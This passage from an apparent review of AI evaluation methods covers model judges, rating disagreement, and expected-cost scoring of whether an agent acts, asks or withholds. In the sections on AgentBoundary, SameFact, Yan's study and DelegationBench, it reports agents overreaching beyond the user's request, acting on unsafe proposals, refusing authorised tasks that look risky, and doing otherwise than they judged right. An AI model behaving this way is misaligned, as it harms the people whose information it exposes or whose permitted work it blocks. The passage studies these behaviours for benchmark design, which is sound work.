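Forced choice is a particular problem when torn people pick one answer and torn models pick the other. Suppose the "partly torn" group rates the surgery case. A strict judge rates only "inappropriate" as reasonable. A flexible judge rates both answers as reasonable, but picks "appropriate" when it must choose.

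| Check | Strict judge | Flexible judge |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority label | Yes | No |
| Picks an answer that at least half the raters find reasonable | Yes | Yes |
| Mean squared error against the share who find each answer reasonable (.75 and .55) | .18 | .13 |

The usual check favours the strict judge, although the flexible one is closer to what these people think.

In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, this effect mattered more than carelessness for choosing between judges, because careless human answers distort every judge's score in similar ways and often leave the ranking unchanged. In the same simulations, completing the set of answers with a "both" option made one rating per item about as useful for selecting judges as three ratings without it.

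The researchers then tested five language models as judges of toxic comments. The human raters had chosen "very toxic", "toxic", or an answer that combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Some who gave the combined answer might also have accepted "toxic", but they weren't asked, so the researchers tried several values for the share who would have. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half the raters would accept that label, and measured how often each model's ratings led to the same decision.

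| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .61 | .06 |
| .1 | .66 | .26 |
| .2 | .68 | .52 |
| .3 | .55 | .84 |
| .4 | .42 | 1.00 |

Checking against majority labels always selected Claude Sonnet 3.5. At an assumed share of .3, its score was about 34 per cent lower than Mistral Small's, a gap that matches the largest loss reported in the paper's summary. But at shares of .2 or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the better choice, and one of the measures based on response sets wrongly selected Mistral Small.

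Mistral Small's scores are also what we would expect from a judge that called almost every comment toxic. At a share of .4, a comment can count as toxic when only a sixth of raters called it toxic, so a judge that flags everything does very well. The case study is therefore weak evidence that using any particular measure leads to better judges, but it does show that the choice can depend on something forced-choice answers leave out.

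Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more widely in the final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, judges selected with the usual forced-choice checks performed 31 per cent worse than those selected using response sets.

### Five model judges and 94 people

Wu and colleagues gave five model judges the same survey that 94 people had completed about a language model's replies in privacy-sensitive scenarios. Each judge rated all 90 replies five times.

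| Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People with one another | Krippendorff's alpha | .36 |
| The five judges with one another | Krippendorff's alpha | .78 |
| Each judge with itself, over five runs | Krippendorff's alpha | above .88 |
| Each judge's average ratings with people's | Rank correlation | .24 to .68 |

The judges agreed with one another far more than people did, but their ratings only weakly to moderately predicted which replies people would rate highly. Sampling error explains some of this, because each human average came from only about five people. If we treat .36 as the reliability of one person's rating, even a judge whose ratings matched the whole population's average would correlate only about .86 with an average of five. The judges' actual correlations were still substantially lower than that.

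The judges sometimes overlooked obviously private data, such as credit card details, and these mistakes had nothing to do with contested norms. In other cases they disagreed with the participants, for example by treating clients' first names as harmless. GPT-5 both wrote the replies and served as one of the judges, which could have made its ratings more generous.

The judges also failed to reproduce the spread of people's opinions. When people rated whether a reply respected privacy norms, at least one person disagreed with the others in 88 per cent of scenarios. Asking a judge the same question repeatedly wouldn't reproduce this spread. If a judge objected to the surgery disclosure in 19 of 20 runs, we would know how much its answers vary, but not how many people would object.

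Designers also cannot assume that a judge will always be as consistent as these five were. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) examines how inconsistent judges are with themselves across several text-generation tasks.

### Detailed definitions and clearer rubrics

Two studies from 2026 tried to make judges more consistent by improving their instructions. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote long definitions of three kinds of harmful conversation. The definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long and includes decision rules, exclusions and worked examples. Three people and three language models used the definitions to label 392 conversations from a safety benchmark. The table shows how often each trio was not unanimous about whether the user was trying to cause or obtain harm.

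| Category | Three people, per 1,000 conversations | Three models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The gap for harassment amounts to about two of the 392 conversations, so only the result for non-violent crime is large. The rule on piracy may account for much of that result. The definition of non-violent crime covers piracy, but three of the four annotators in the wider study didn't flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, and Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases. They suggest the annotators relied on a feeling that piracy isn't really a crime.

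That is an error if the annotators' job is to apply the definition. If the researchers had wanted to know what people consider a crime, the annotators' answers would have been the evidence, and it would not have mattered that the models all agreed. Similarly, if a definition in the surgery case forbade an assistant from giving a medical reason without recorded consent, three models could all correctly classify the message as breaking this rule while eight of twenty people still found it appropriate.

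A detailed definition can also conflict with the judgments of the people it is supposed to represent. An early definition of harassment excluded political criticism of public figures, and labels based on it missed 65 per cent of the conversations that the annotators considered harassment. All four annotators had flagged 23 of the 26 missed conversations, many of which were requests to invent defamatory claims about politicians. After several revisions to the definition, labels based on it still missed 48 per cent.

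Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether judges' disagreements could guide improvements to a rubric (the list of criteria a judge applies) without human labels. Five models from three companies rated a set of items on each criterion. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria, chosen at random.

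Rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement between the judges from an alpha of .577 to .646 on a dataset of news summaries, while rewriting the randomly chosen ones made almost no difference. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The rank correlation was .501 with the original rubric and .494 with the new one, though the data are compatible with an improvement of up to about .02.

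The procedure had no clear effect on either kind of agreement in two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of everyday dialogue. In the medical data, the rewritten criteria applied to only 15 per cent of the items, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

Rewriting a rubric can make judges agree more without making them more accurate. Suppose a rubric tells judges to "respect colleagues' privacy", and they disagree about whether this rules out mentioning the surgery. An editor could rewrite the rule as "never mention medical facts" or as "mention medical facts only to people who need them to arrange cover". Either version could make the judges unanimous, but the two versions would lead to opposite verdicts on the surgery. The judges' original answers don't show which version people would prefer. Han and Kim therefore suggest using judges' disagreements to find unclear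 criteria, and a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

The two studies are compatible because Berlin and Swanda mainly measured how consistently models apply a document, while Han and Kim also measured whether greater consistency brought models' judgments closer to people's. Berlin and Swanda found that models matched human labels better with the full definitions than with shorter ones, but people had decided what those definitions should cover.

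Disagreement between judges limits how accurate they can be. If two judges differ on 30 per cent of yes-or-no items that each have one right answer, one of them is wrong every time they differ, so their error rates must average at least 15 per cent. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because judges can make the same mistake. If three judges are each wrong on 10 per cent of items, their majority is wrong about 3 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time when they all fail on the same items. Shared errors are a realistic concern, since all four models in the study of 90 societies underestimated how much everyday norms differ.

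### AltRA-Test

Designers need some way to decide whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. Earlier statistical tests required the same people to label every item, which is rarely practical when each rater sees only a few. *AltRA-Test* removes this requirement by asking whether replacing one human answer per item with the model's answer makes a panel less consistent. It works as follows:

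1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human answers for each.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these all-human panels.
3. Replace one randomly chosen answer per item with the model's, and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the mixed panels' alpha stays within an allowed margin in at least 95 per cent of rounds.

The default margin for panels of three is a tenth of the human disagreement, or .1 × (1 − α). If human alpha is .36, as in the study by Wu and colleagues, the margin allows alpha to fall by up to .064 when one answer is replaced. If human alpha is .80, the limit is .02. When human alpha is below .1, the margin is wide enough that a model answering at random can pass. The paper therefore recommends the test only if human alpha is at least .2.

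The researchers tested 201 combinations of 18 models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 combinations (35 per cent) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47 per cent) with the best prompt for each. Results depended heavily on the task, but models also differed on the same task. On one dataset of moral judgments about real-life anecdotes, replacing a human answer with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from .38 to .45, while replacing it with one from Qwen3-14B lowered alpha to .10.

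One image dataset has known correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the right models passed the test. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when each item has a right answer.

Testing a model judge by whether it can replace a human rater without lowering agreement favours judges that follow the majority on contested items. In the surgery case, two of the twenty raters picked at random agree 49 per cent of the time, while a model that always answers "inappropriate" agrees with 60 per cent of the raters. In a panel of three, replacing one person with this model raises average pairwise agreement from 49 to 56 per cent. Replacing that person with a model that always answers "appropriate" lowers it to 43 per cent. On a benchmark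 full of such cases, a judge could pass because it never gave the minority's answer.

The paper acknowledges this and offers two variations. The equivalence version also fails a model that makes panels too consistent. The group version runs the test separately within each group of raters. In a set of 350 chatbot conversations from DICES, four models passed with all the raters together, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

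A model passes the test only if the data show that it is good enough, so it can fail in one group because the data are too noisy. Running the test 13 times creates more chances for that to happen, and human alpha across the whole dataset was only .20, the lowest level at which the paper recommends the test. The three models' failures are a good reason to collect more answers from Latinx raters before using those models, but they don't prove that the models misrepresent this group.

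### Choosing a human check for contested items

A model judge is easiest to justify when it only has to identify what a message contains. For example, a designer could ask it whether the assistant told the manager about the surgery, gave only the return date or said nothing. The designer can then look up how people judged that disclosure in that situation, so the judge doesn't have to decide which side of the 12 to 8 split is right. People should still read a sample of the messages, because a judge that overlooks credit card details could also overlook a diagnosis.

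A model judge can also reasonably apply a written policy that somebody has the authority to set. To test the judge, people who know the policy should label a sample that includes borderline cases, and the judge should at least beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The model judges that Im tested on policy compliance did not beat that baseline.

Using a model judge to supply the appropriateness judgment itself requires much stronger evidence. A single verdict can't represent a split, so the designer should ask the judge to predict what share of people would object, or what share would find each answer reasonable. The designer can then check these predictions against new human ratings, and should report contested items separately so that accuracy on easy items doesn't hide errors on contested ones. About 100 contested items would be a sensible start, although that number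 comes from *AltRA-Test*, which answers a different question.

The designer can score the predictions by squared error, which works with small panels, and compare them with a baseline that always predicts the average split. If the benchmark reports results by group, the designer should check the predictions for each group separately. Giving the judge some human annotations of the same scenario may help, as it did in PrivacyAlign, but the ratings used for the check must come from other people. The designer should repeat the check whenever the judge or its rubric changes. If the judge can't beat the baseline, people should rate the contested items instead.

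## How to score one action by an agent when people are split

Even with data showing that people split 12 to 8 over the surgery disclosure, an assistant has to choose whether to mention the surgery, give only the return date, or ask the user first. A benchmark that scores that choice needs a rule for turning the raters' split into a score for each action.

The table applies several rules to the surgery case. It assumes that the twelve raters who object to the disclosure want the assistant to leave the surgery out, and that the eight who accept it want the surgery included.

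| Scoring rule | Mentions the surgery | Gives only the return date | Asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the majority | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop contested items | no score | no score | no score |
| Accept any action that a third of raters support | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accept any action that half of raters support | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Match the majority, with credit for asking | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost (lower is better) | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

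Scoring an action by whether it matches the majority view penalises an agent as heavily for asking a question as for wrongly disclosing information. Dropping items on which people are split avoids this, but excludes the situations in which asking is most useful.

Accepting any action with enough support makes sense if the benchmark should catch only behaviour that hardly anyone would defend. However, the result depends on the threshold, and the rule needs a reasonably large panel. With three raters, a single vote is a third of the panel. If 95 per cent of people object to a disclosure, at least one of three raters will still accept it 14 per cent of the time, and the agent then gets full marks.

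If questions earn credit, an agent that asks about everything would get full marks on every contested item. It should therefore lose points for asking when the answer is obvious. To decide how many, the designer has to compare the burden of a question with the harm of a mistake.

### Working out the expected cost

The expected cost of an action a is:

C(a) = Σₖ hₖλ(a, k)

Here hₖ is the share of raters who hold view k, and λ(a, k) is the loss from the action if that view is right. Suppose the loss is 5 for a wrongful disclosure, 1 for needlessly withholding the reason, and 0.3 for asking the user. The expected loss is then .6 × 5 = 3.0 for mentioning the surgery, .4 × 1 = 0.4 for giving only the return date, and 0.3 for asking, so asking is narrowly the best action.

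With these costs, an agent should mention the surgery if fewer than 6 per cent of people would object, leave it out if more than 70 per cent would, and ask in between. If it can't ask, it should mention the surgery only when fewer than one person in six would object. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold to test whether a model's choices follow from its stated beliefs and the costs it is given.

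The best action changes with the costs, even if the split stays at 12 to 8:

| Situation | Cost of disclosure, withholding, question | Mention | Return date only | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 5, 1, 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Ask |
| The user is busy | 5, 1, 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Return date only |
| The manager has to plan months of cover | 5, 4, 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 | Ask |
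| The colleague is about to resume heavy lifting, and the user is slow to reply | 1, 5, 1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Mention |

The calculation also depends on what raters meant by "appropriate". If four of the eight who accept the disclosure think the assistant may mention the surgery but needn't, they lose nothing when it gives only the return date. The expected loss from withholding then falls to 0.2, and withholding becomes the best action in the original case. A designer who uses expected losses should therefore ask raters about each action separately.

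Robotics researchers already score systems in this way. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) presents a program that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. On household instructions, the program's average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods. The program estimates probabilities separately from the penalties, so an operator can change the penalties without refitting the program. Raising the penalty for unsafe actions makes the robot ask more often but not refuse more often.

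### When a question is worth asking

The figure of 0.3 is based on the assumption that the user's answer settles the matter. More realistically, as Derner shows, the expected loss from asking is the loss from the question itself plus the expected loss from whatever the system does after the reply. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to language-model agents, which weigh the expected benefit of an answer against the user's effort in giving it.

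Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the colleague agreed to the disclosure, and the user knows whether they did. In the expanded versions of the surgery case, only 1 rater in 20 objected if the colleague had agreed, but 16 in 20 objected if nobody had asked the colleague. If the assistant doesn't ask the user, its best choice is to give only the return date, with an expected loss of .4 × .95 + .6 × .20 = 0.50. If it asks, it can mention the surgery only when the colleague agreed, with an expected loss of .4 × .25 + .6 × .20 = 0.22 before the penalty for asking. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.28, slightly less than the 0.3 penalty. It would be worthwhile if the chance of consent were 50 per cent.

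Asking the user a question works because the user can supply a missing fact. Raters still split 10 to 10 on one expanded version of the case, and in that version the user's answer would show only which side they are on. A benchmark should give most credit for questions whose answers would change how people judge the action.

Users may also approve things they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who had to approve or reject each action approved 40 per cent of the overreaching ones. Another group set standing rules in advance and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked them about overreaching actions, they approved 133 of 199.

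Some of those approvals were probably sensible. About 90 per cent of respondents approved of an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. But under the original costs, asking is worse than withholding if the user approves more than one in thirty wrongful disclosures. Asking costs 0.3 + 3w, where w is the share of wrongful disclosures the user approves.

### Who should set the costs

A benchmark that only counts errors implicitly assigns them weights, because it treats a wrongful disclosure and a needless omission as equally bad. *What should AI see?* (2022) makes this point about systems that recognise objects in street scenes, and uses an online survey to let the public set the weights for mistaking one kind of object for another. Derner leaves the weights to the robot's operator and says that they "state a preference rather than an estimate".

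In the surgery case, a wrongful disclosure would mostly harm the colleague, missing information would harm the manager, and a question would burden the user. It would be reasonable to ask each group about the burden it would bear, but hard to put the answers on one scale. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of when people ask clarifying questions, notes that such burdens have no obvious common unit. It adds that asking can have social drawbacks, such as seeming incompetent to a superior.

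A single penalty for asking questions probably won't suit every task either. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults, found that how much automation people wanted varied substantially between areas of life, and that many wanted an agent to do most of the work while they kept some control. Designers shouldn't infer the penalty from how often people click "approve". *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

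The best solution is to consider more than one weighting of the errors. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donor kidneys, weights its two kinds of error by seven ratios specified in advance and reports results for each. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) finds the range of ratios over which judges' own decisions are preferable to an algorithm's.

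We can do the same with figures from Tamber and colleagues' PrivacyAlign. A prompt that emphasised privacy reduced the share of Claude Opus 4.7's messages that leaked sensitive information from 34.1 to 22.8 per cent, but raised the share that omitted relevant information from 10.8 to 16.5 per cent. The prompt is an improvement for anyone who thinks a leak is more than half as bad as an omission.

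### DelegationBench

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether agents ask when they should. It has 156 short invented scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. A model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Ten models each judged every scenario five times.

The benchmark includes 48 matched pairs, with 12 for each of four features: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, and whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the agent proposes moving a meeting to 3 p.m. In one version the user has asked for this, and in the other the user has asked only for a list of calendar conflicts.

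Three computer science students labelled all the scenarios. They were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70, and gave three different answers on 7. Krippendorff's alpha was .543 for whether the agent should act and .437 for the choice among all four responses. Pochampally treats the majority labels as "an informed reference point, not as ground truth".

To test whether agreement with these labels shows good judgment, Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. The rule was to request information if the text contained one of 15 phrases, ask permission if a risky word appeared outside the instruction, and otherwise act. It matched the majority label on 69.1 per cent of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. Yet its output changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, while the models' rates of acting moved in the expected direction in 22 to 34 pairs.

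This is strong evidence that a high agreement score doesn't prove a system responds to the right features. But responding to more pairs isn't always better, because the annotators' own votes moved in the expected direction in only 20 pairs. Small changes in opinion wouldn't show up with only three votes per scenario.

People and models differed most over actions the user hadn't requested. When the request no longer covered the action, the share of annotators' votes for acting fell from 80.6 to 52.8 per cent, while the models' rates of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The majority label doesn't show most of the shift in annotators' votes, because the majority still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 scenarios where the user hadn't requested the action.

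Agreement also depended on how divided the annotators were. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the highest-scoring model, matched the majority on 83.5 per cent of unanimous scenarios and 62.0 per cent of those that split two to one. The second figure is not far below the annotators' own rate, since they matched the majority on those scenarios only two-thirds of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one annotator 53 per cent of the time and with another 78 per cent, although the ranking of the models changed little from one annotator to another.

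Pochampally doesn't estimate how much worse it is to act wrongly than to stop needlessly, but the published error rates show that the best model depends on this ratio. When errors are weighted by how bad they are, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has the lowest total if acting wrongly is at least .93 times as bad as stopping needlessly. Gemini 3.6 Flash does best if the ratio is between about .27 and .93, and Claude Sonnet 5 does best just below that range.

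Three students with similar training can't represent the people who use office assistants, or those whose information the assistants handle. Each feature's pairs came from only three kinds of scenario, and 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else. Equivalent ways of asking the question changed one model's rate of acting by up to 52.5 points. The keyword rule's success is still convincing, because one counterexample is enough to show that agreement can mislead.

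### Judging an action and taking it

Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models could ask the user a question at any point, but every model asked less often than it had chosen to ask permission when judging the same scenarios. The rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but only from 19.2 to 15.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

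The two tests differed in several ways. When the models had to act, they constructed the action themselves, and the prompt didn't show them the proposed action or mention permission. The results show that judgments are a poor guide to how often an agent will ask, but they don't show why.

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It uses 300 pairs of scenarios, each pair differing in one fact, such as whether a policy permitted an upload. Six models saw the proposed action both when judging it and when choosing what to do. In all six, the fact affected choices less than judgments. Facts about consent or the permitted scope of an action changed judgments by 31 to 47 percentage points, but choices by only 2 to 28.

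GLM-4.7-Flash, one of the six models, took the proposed action in 98.3 per cent of unsafe trials, almost as often as in safe ones. Presenting the choice as a checkpoint made all six models more responsive to the facts, by 8 to 29 points. Part of the gap therefore seems to depend on whether the prompt draws attention to the decision.

An assistant might say that it shouldn't mention a colleague's surgery, then include it when drafting an update. A benchmark therefore needs to test both what an agent says it should do and what it does. It is easier to establish what an agent did than whether it was appropriate. In CI-Work, Fu and colleagues found that pairs of people agreed 84 to 86 per cent of the time on whether an agent had used sensitive information. Their model judge usually agreed with people too, but in 38 of the 43 cases where it didn't, it had missed a use of sensitive information.

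### Comparing an agent's weights with people's

A matched pair is a small factorial vignette experiment, so it gives the agent a weight for the feature that changes:

wₖ = P(agent acts | feature k present) − P(agent acts | feature k absent)

People can judge the same pairs, which gives each person a weight on the same scale. These weights are a simpler version of the ones in Jasso's equations. In DelegationBench, the three annotators' rates of choosing to act fell by 8, 17 and 58 percentage points when the user hadn't requested the action. The least responsive model, Claude Opus 4.8, changed by 78 points, so every model was stricter about scope than the strictest annotator. A larger panel might well include people as strict as the models.

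An agent can match the average weight people give a feature without behaving like any of them. Suppose half of all people are like Ana, who accepts the surgery disclosure only if the colleague consented, and half are like Ben, who objects either way. Consent then raises the average acceptance rate by 50 percentage points. An agent that never mentions the surgery without consent, and mentions it half the time with consent, matches this average. But it treats identical cases differently, which neither Ana nor Ben would do. The benchmark should also report how consistently the agent acts in each version of the case, and what share of people give the feature less weight than the agent does.

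An agent whose weight lies outside the human range isn't necessarily wrong. Software may reasonably stick more closely to its instructions than a human assistant would. For features such as the colleague's gender, the right weight is zero whatever people's answers imply.

Designers also need to vary details that shouldn't change the decision. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in business settings, changes names, identifiers and the order of records while keeping the permission the same. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) separately varies whether a task looks risky and whether the agent has permission. GPT-5.5 was safe in 99.5 per cent of unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7 per cent of authorised tasks that looked risky. It would have looked nearly perfect on a benchmark with only the first kind of task.

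Some materials for comparing agents with people already exist. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) includes vignettes in which someone asks about a coworker's health, with only the recipient changing, from a specialist to an employer or a journalist. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey in which 300 American ChatGPT users rated who could receive their conversations and for what purpose. Consent raised the ratings but didn't fully make up for a sensitive combination of recipient and purpose. A benchmark made only of pairs that differ in one feature would miss this pattern, so designers should also vary some features together.

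Measuring one person's weights precisely is difficult. In simulations based on people's choices between AI responses, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that estimates of a person's weights from two halves of their data correlated at .044 at most. Designers should therefore use a multilevel model to estimate the spread of weights across people. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) concludes that simulated respondents are still far from a robust substitute for people in conjoint experiments, which also vary several features at once.

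### A sample results table

Suppose a benchmark has 160 clear items and 40 contested ones, and each contested item splits raters the way the surgery case does. When an agent judges the contested items, it chooses to disclose on 4, withhold on 16 and ask on 20. When it carries out the same tasks, it discloses on 14, withholds on 22 and asks on 4. The table shows how a designer might report these invented results, using the original costs of 5, 1 and 0.3.

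Yan paid participants $10 for about 11 minutes, which is a rough guide to the cost of collecting the human answers. If people can judge 20 short items in that time, each judgment costs 50 cents.

| Result | Judging | Acting | View it serves | Cost of human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear items: matches the label | 94% | 88% | One right label | $1,500 for 3,000 ratings of all items |
| Contested items: matches the majority | 40% | 55% | One right label | Included above |
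| Contested items: matches what raters expect most people to approve | 45% | 50% | Shared expectations | $500 for a second question |
| Contested items: average cost | 0.61 | 1.30 | Whole distribution | Included above |
| Average cost for people who have managed staff | 0.58 | 0.94 | Separate labels for groups | $1,000 for a larger panel |
| Average cost for people who have not | 0.64 | 1.66 | Separate labels for groups | Included in the larger panel |
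| Contested items: asks the user | 50% | 10% | Missing facts | None |
| Effect of consent on disclosure (middle half of people: 20 to 60 points) | 70 points | 30 points | Separate labels for individuals | $2,400 for four features |
| Effect of the colleague's gender (should be zero) | 0 points | 3 points | Check for prejudice | None |

The estimate for features assumes that 50 people judge 12 pairs for each of the four features. The "acting" column also requires a simulated office, which may cost more to build than all the ratings. Having two people check 200 of the agent's messages would add about $200. An agent that sends the manager nothing would look discreet, so the designer should separately record whether the agent completed the task, as *NormAct* (2026) does for agents in simulated everyday scenes.

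The agent matches the majority more often when it acts than when it judges, because it withholds more often and the majority score gives no credit for asking. But its average penalty more than doubles, because it also discloses more. If the designer published only the majority score, readers would think the agent behaves better than it judges.

The penalty rises much more for people who have never managed anyone, because nine in ten of them object to each disclosure. Asking is the best action for people who have managed staff, with a penalty of 0.3 compared with 0.7 for withholding. For people who haven't, withholding is best, with a penalty of only 0.1.

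A designer with only $1,500 can still publish how often the agent disclosed, withheld and asked on each contested item, along with the raters' split. Readers who disagree with the penalties of 5, 1 and 0.3 can then calculate the score with their own.
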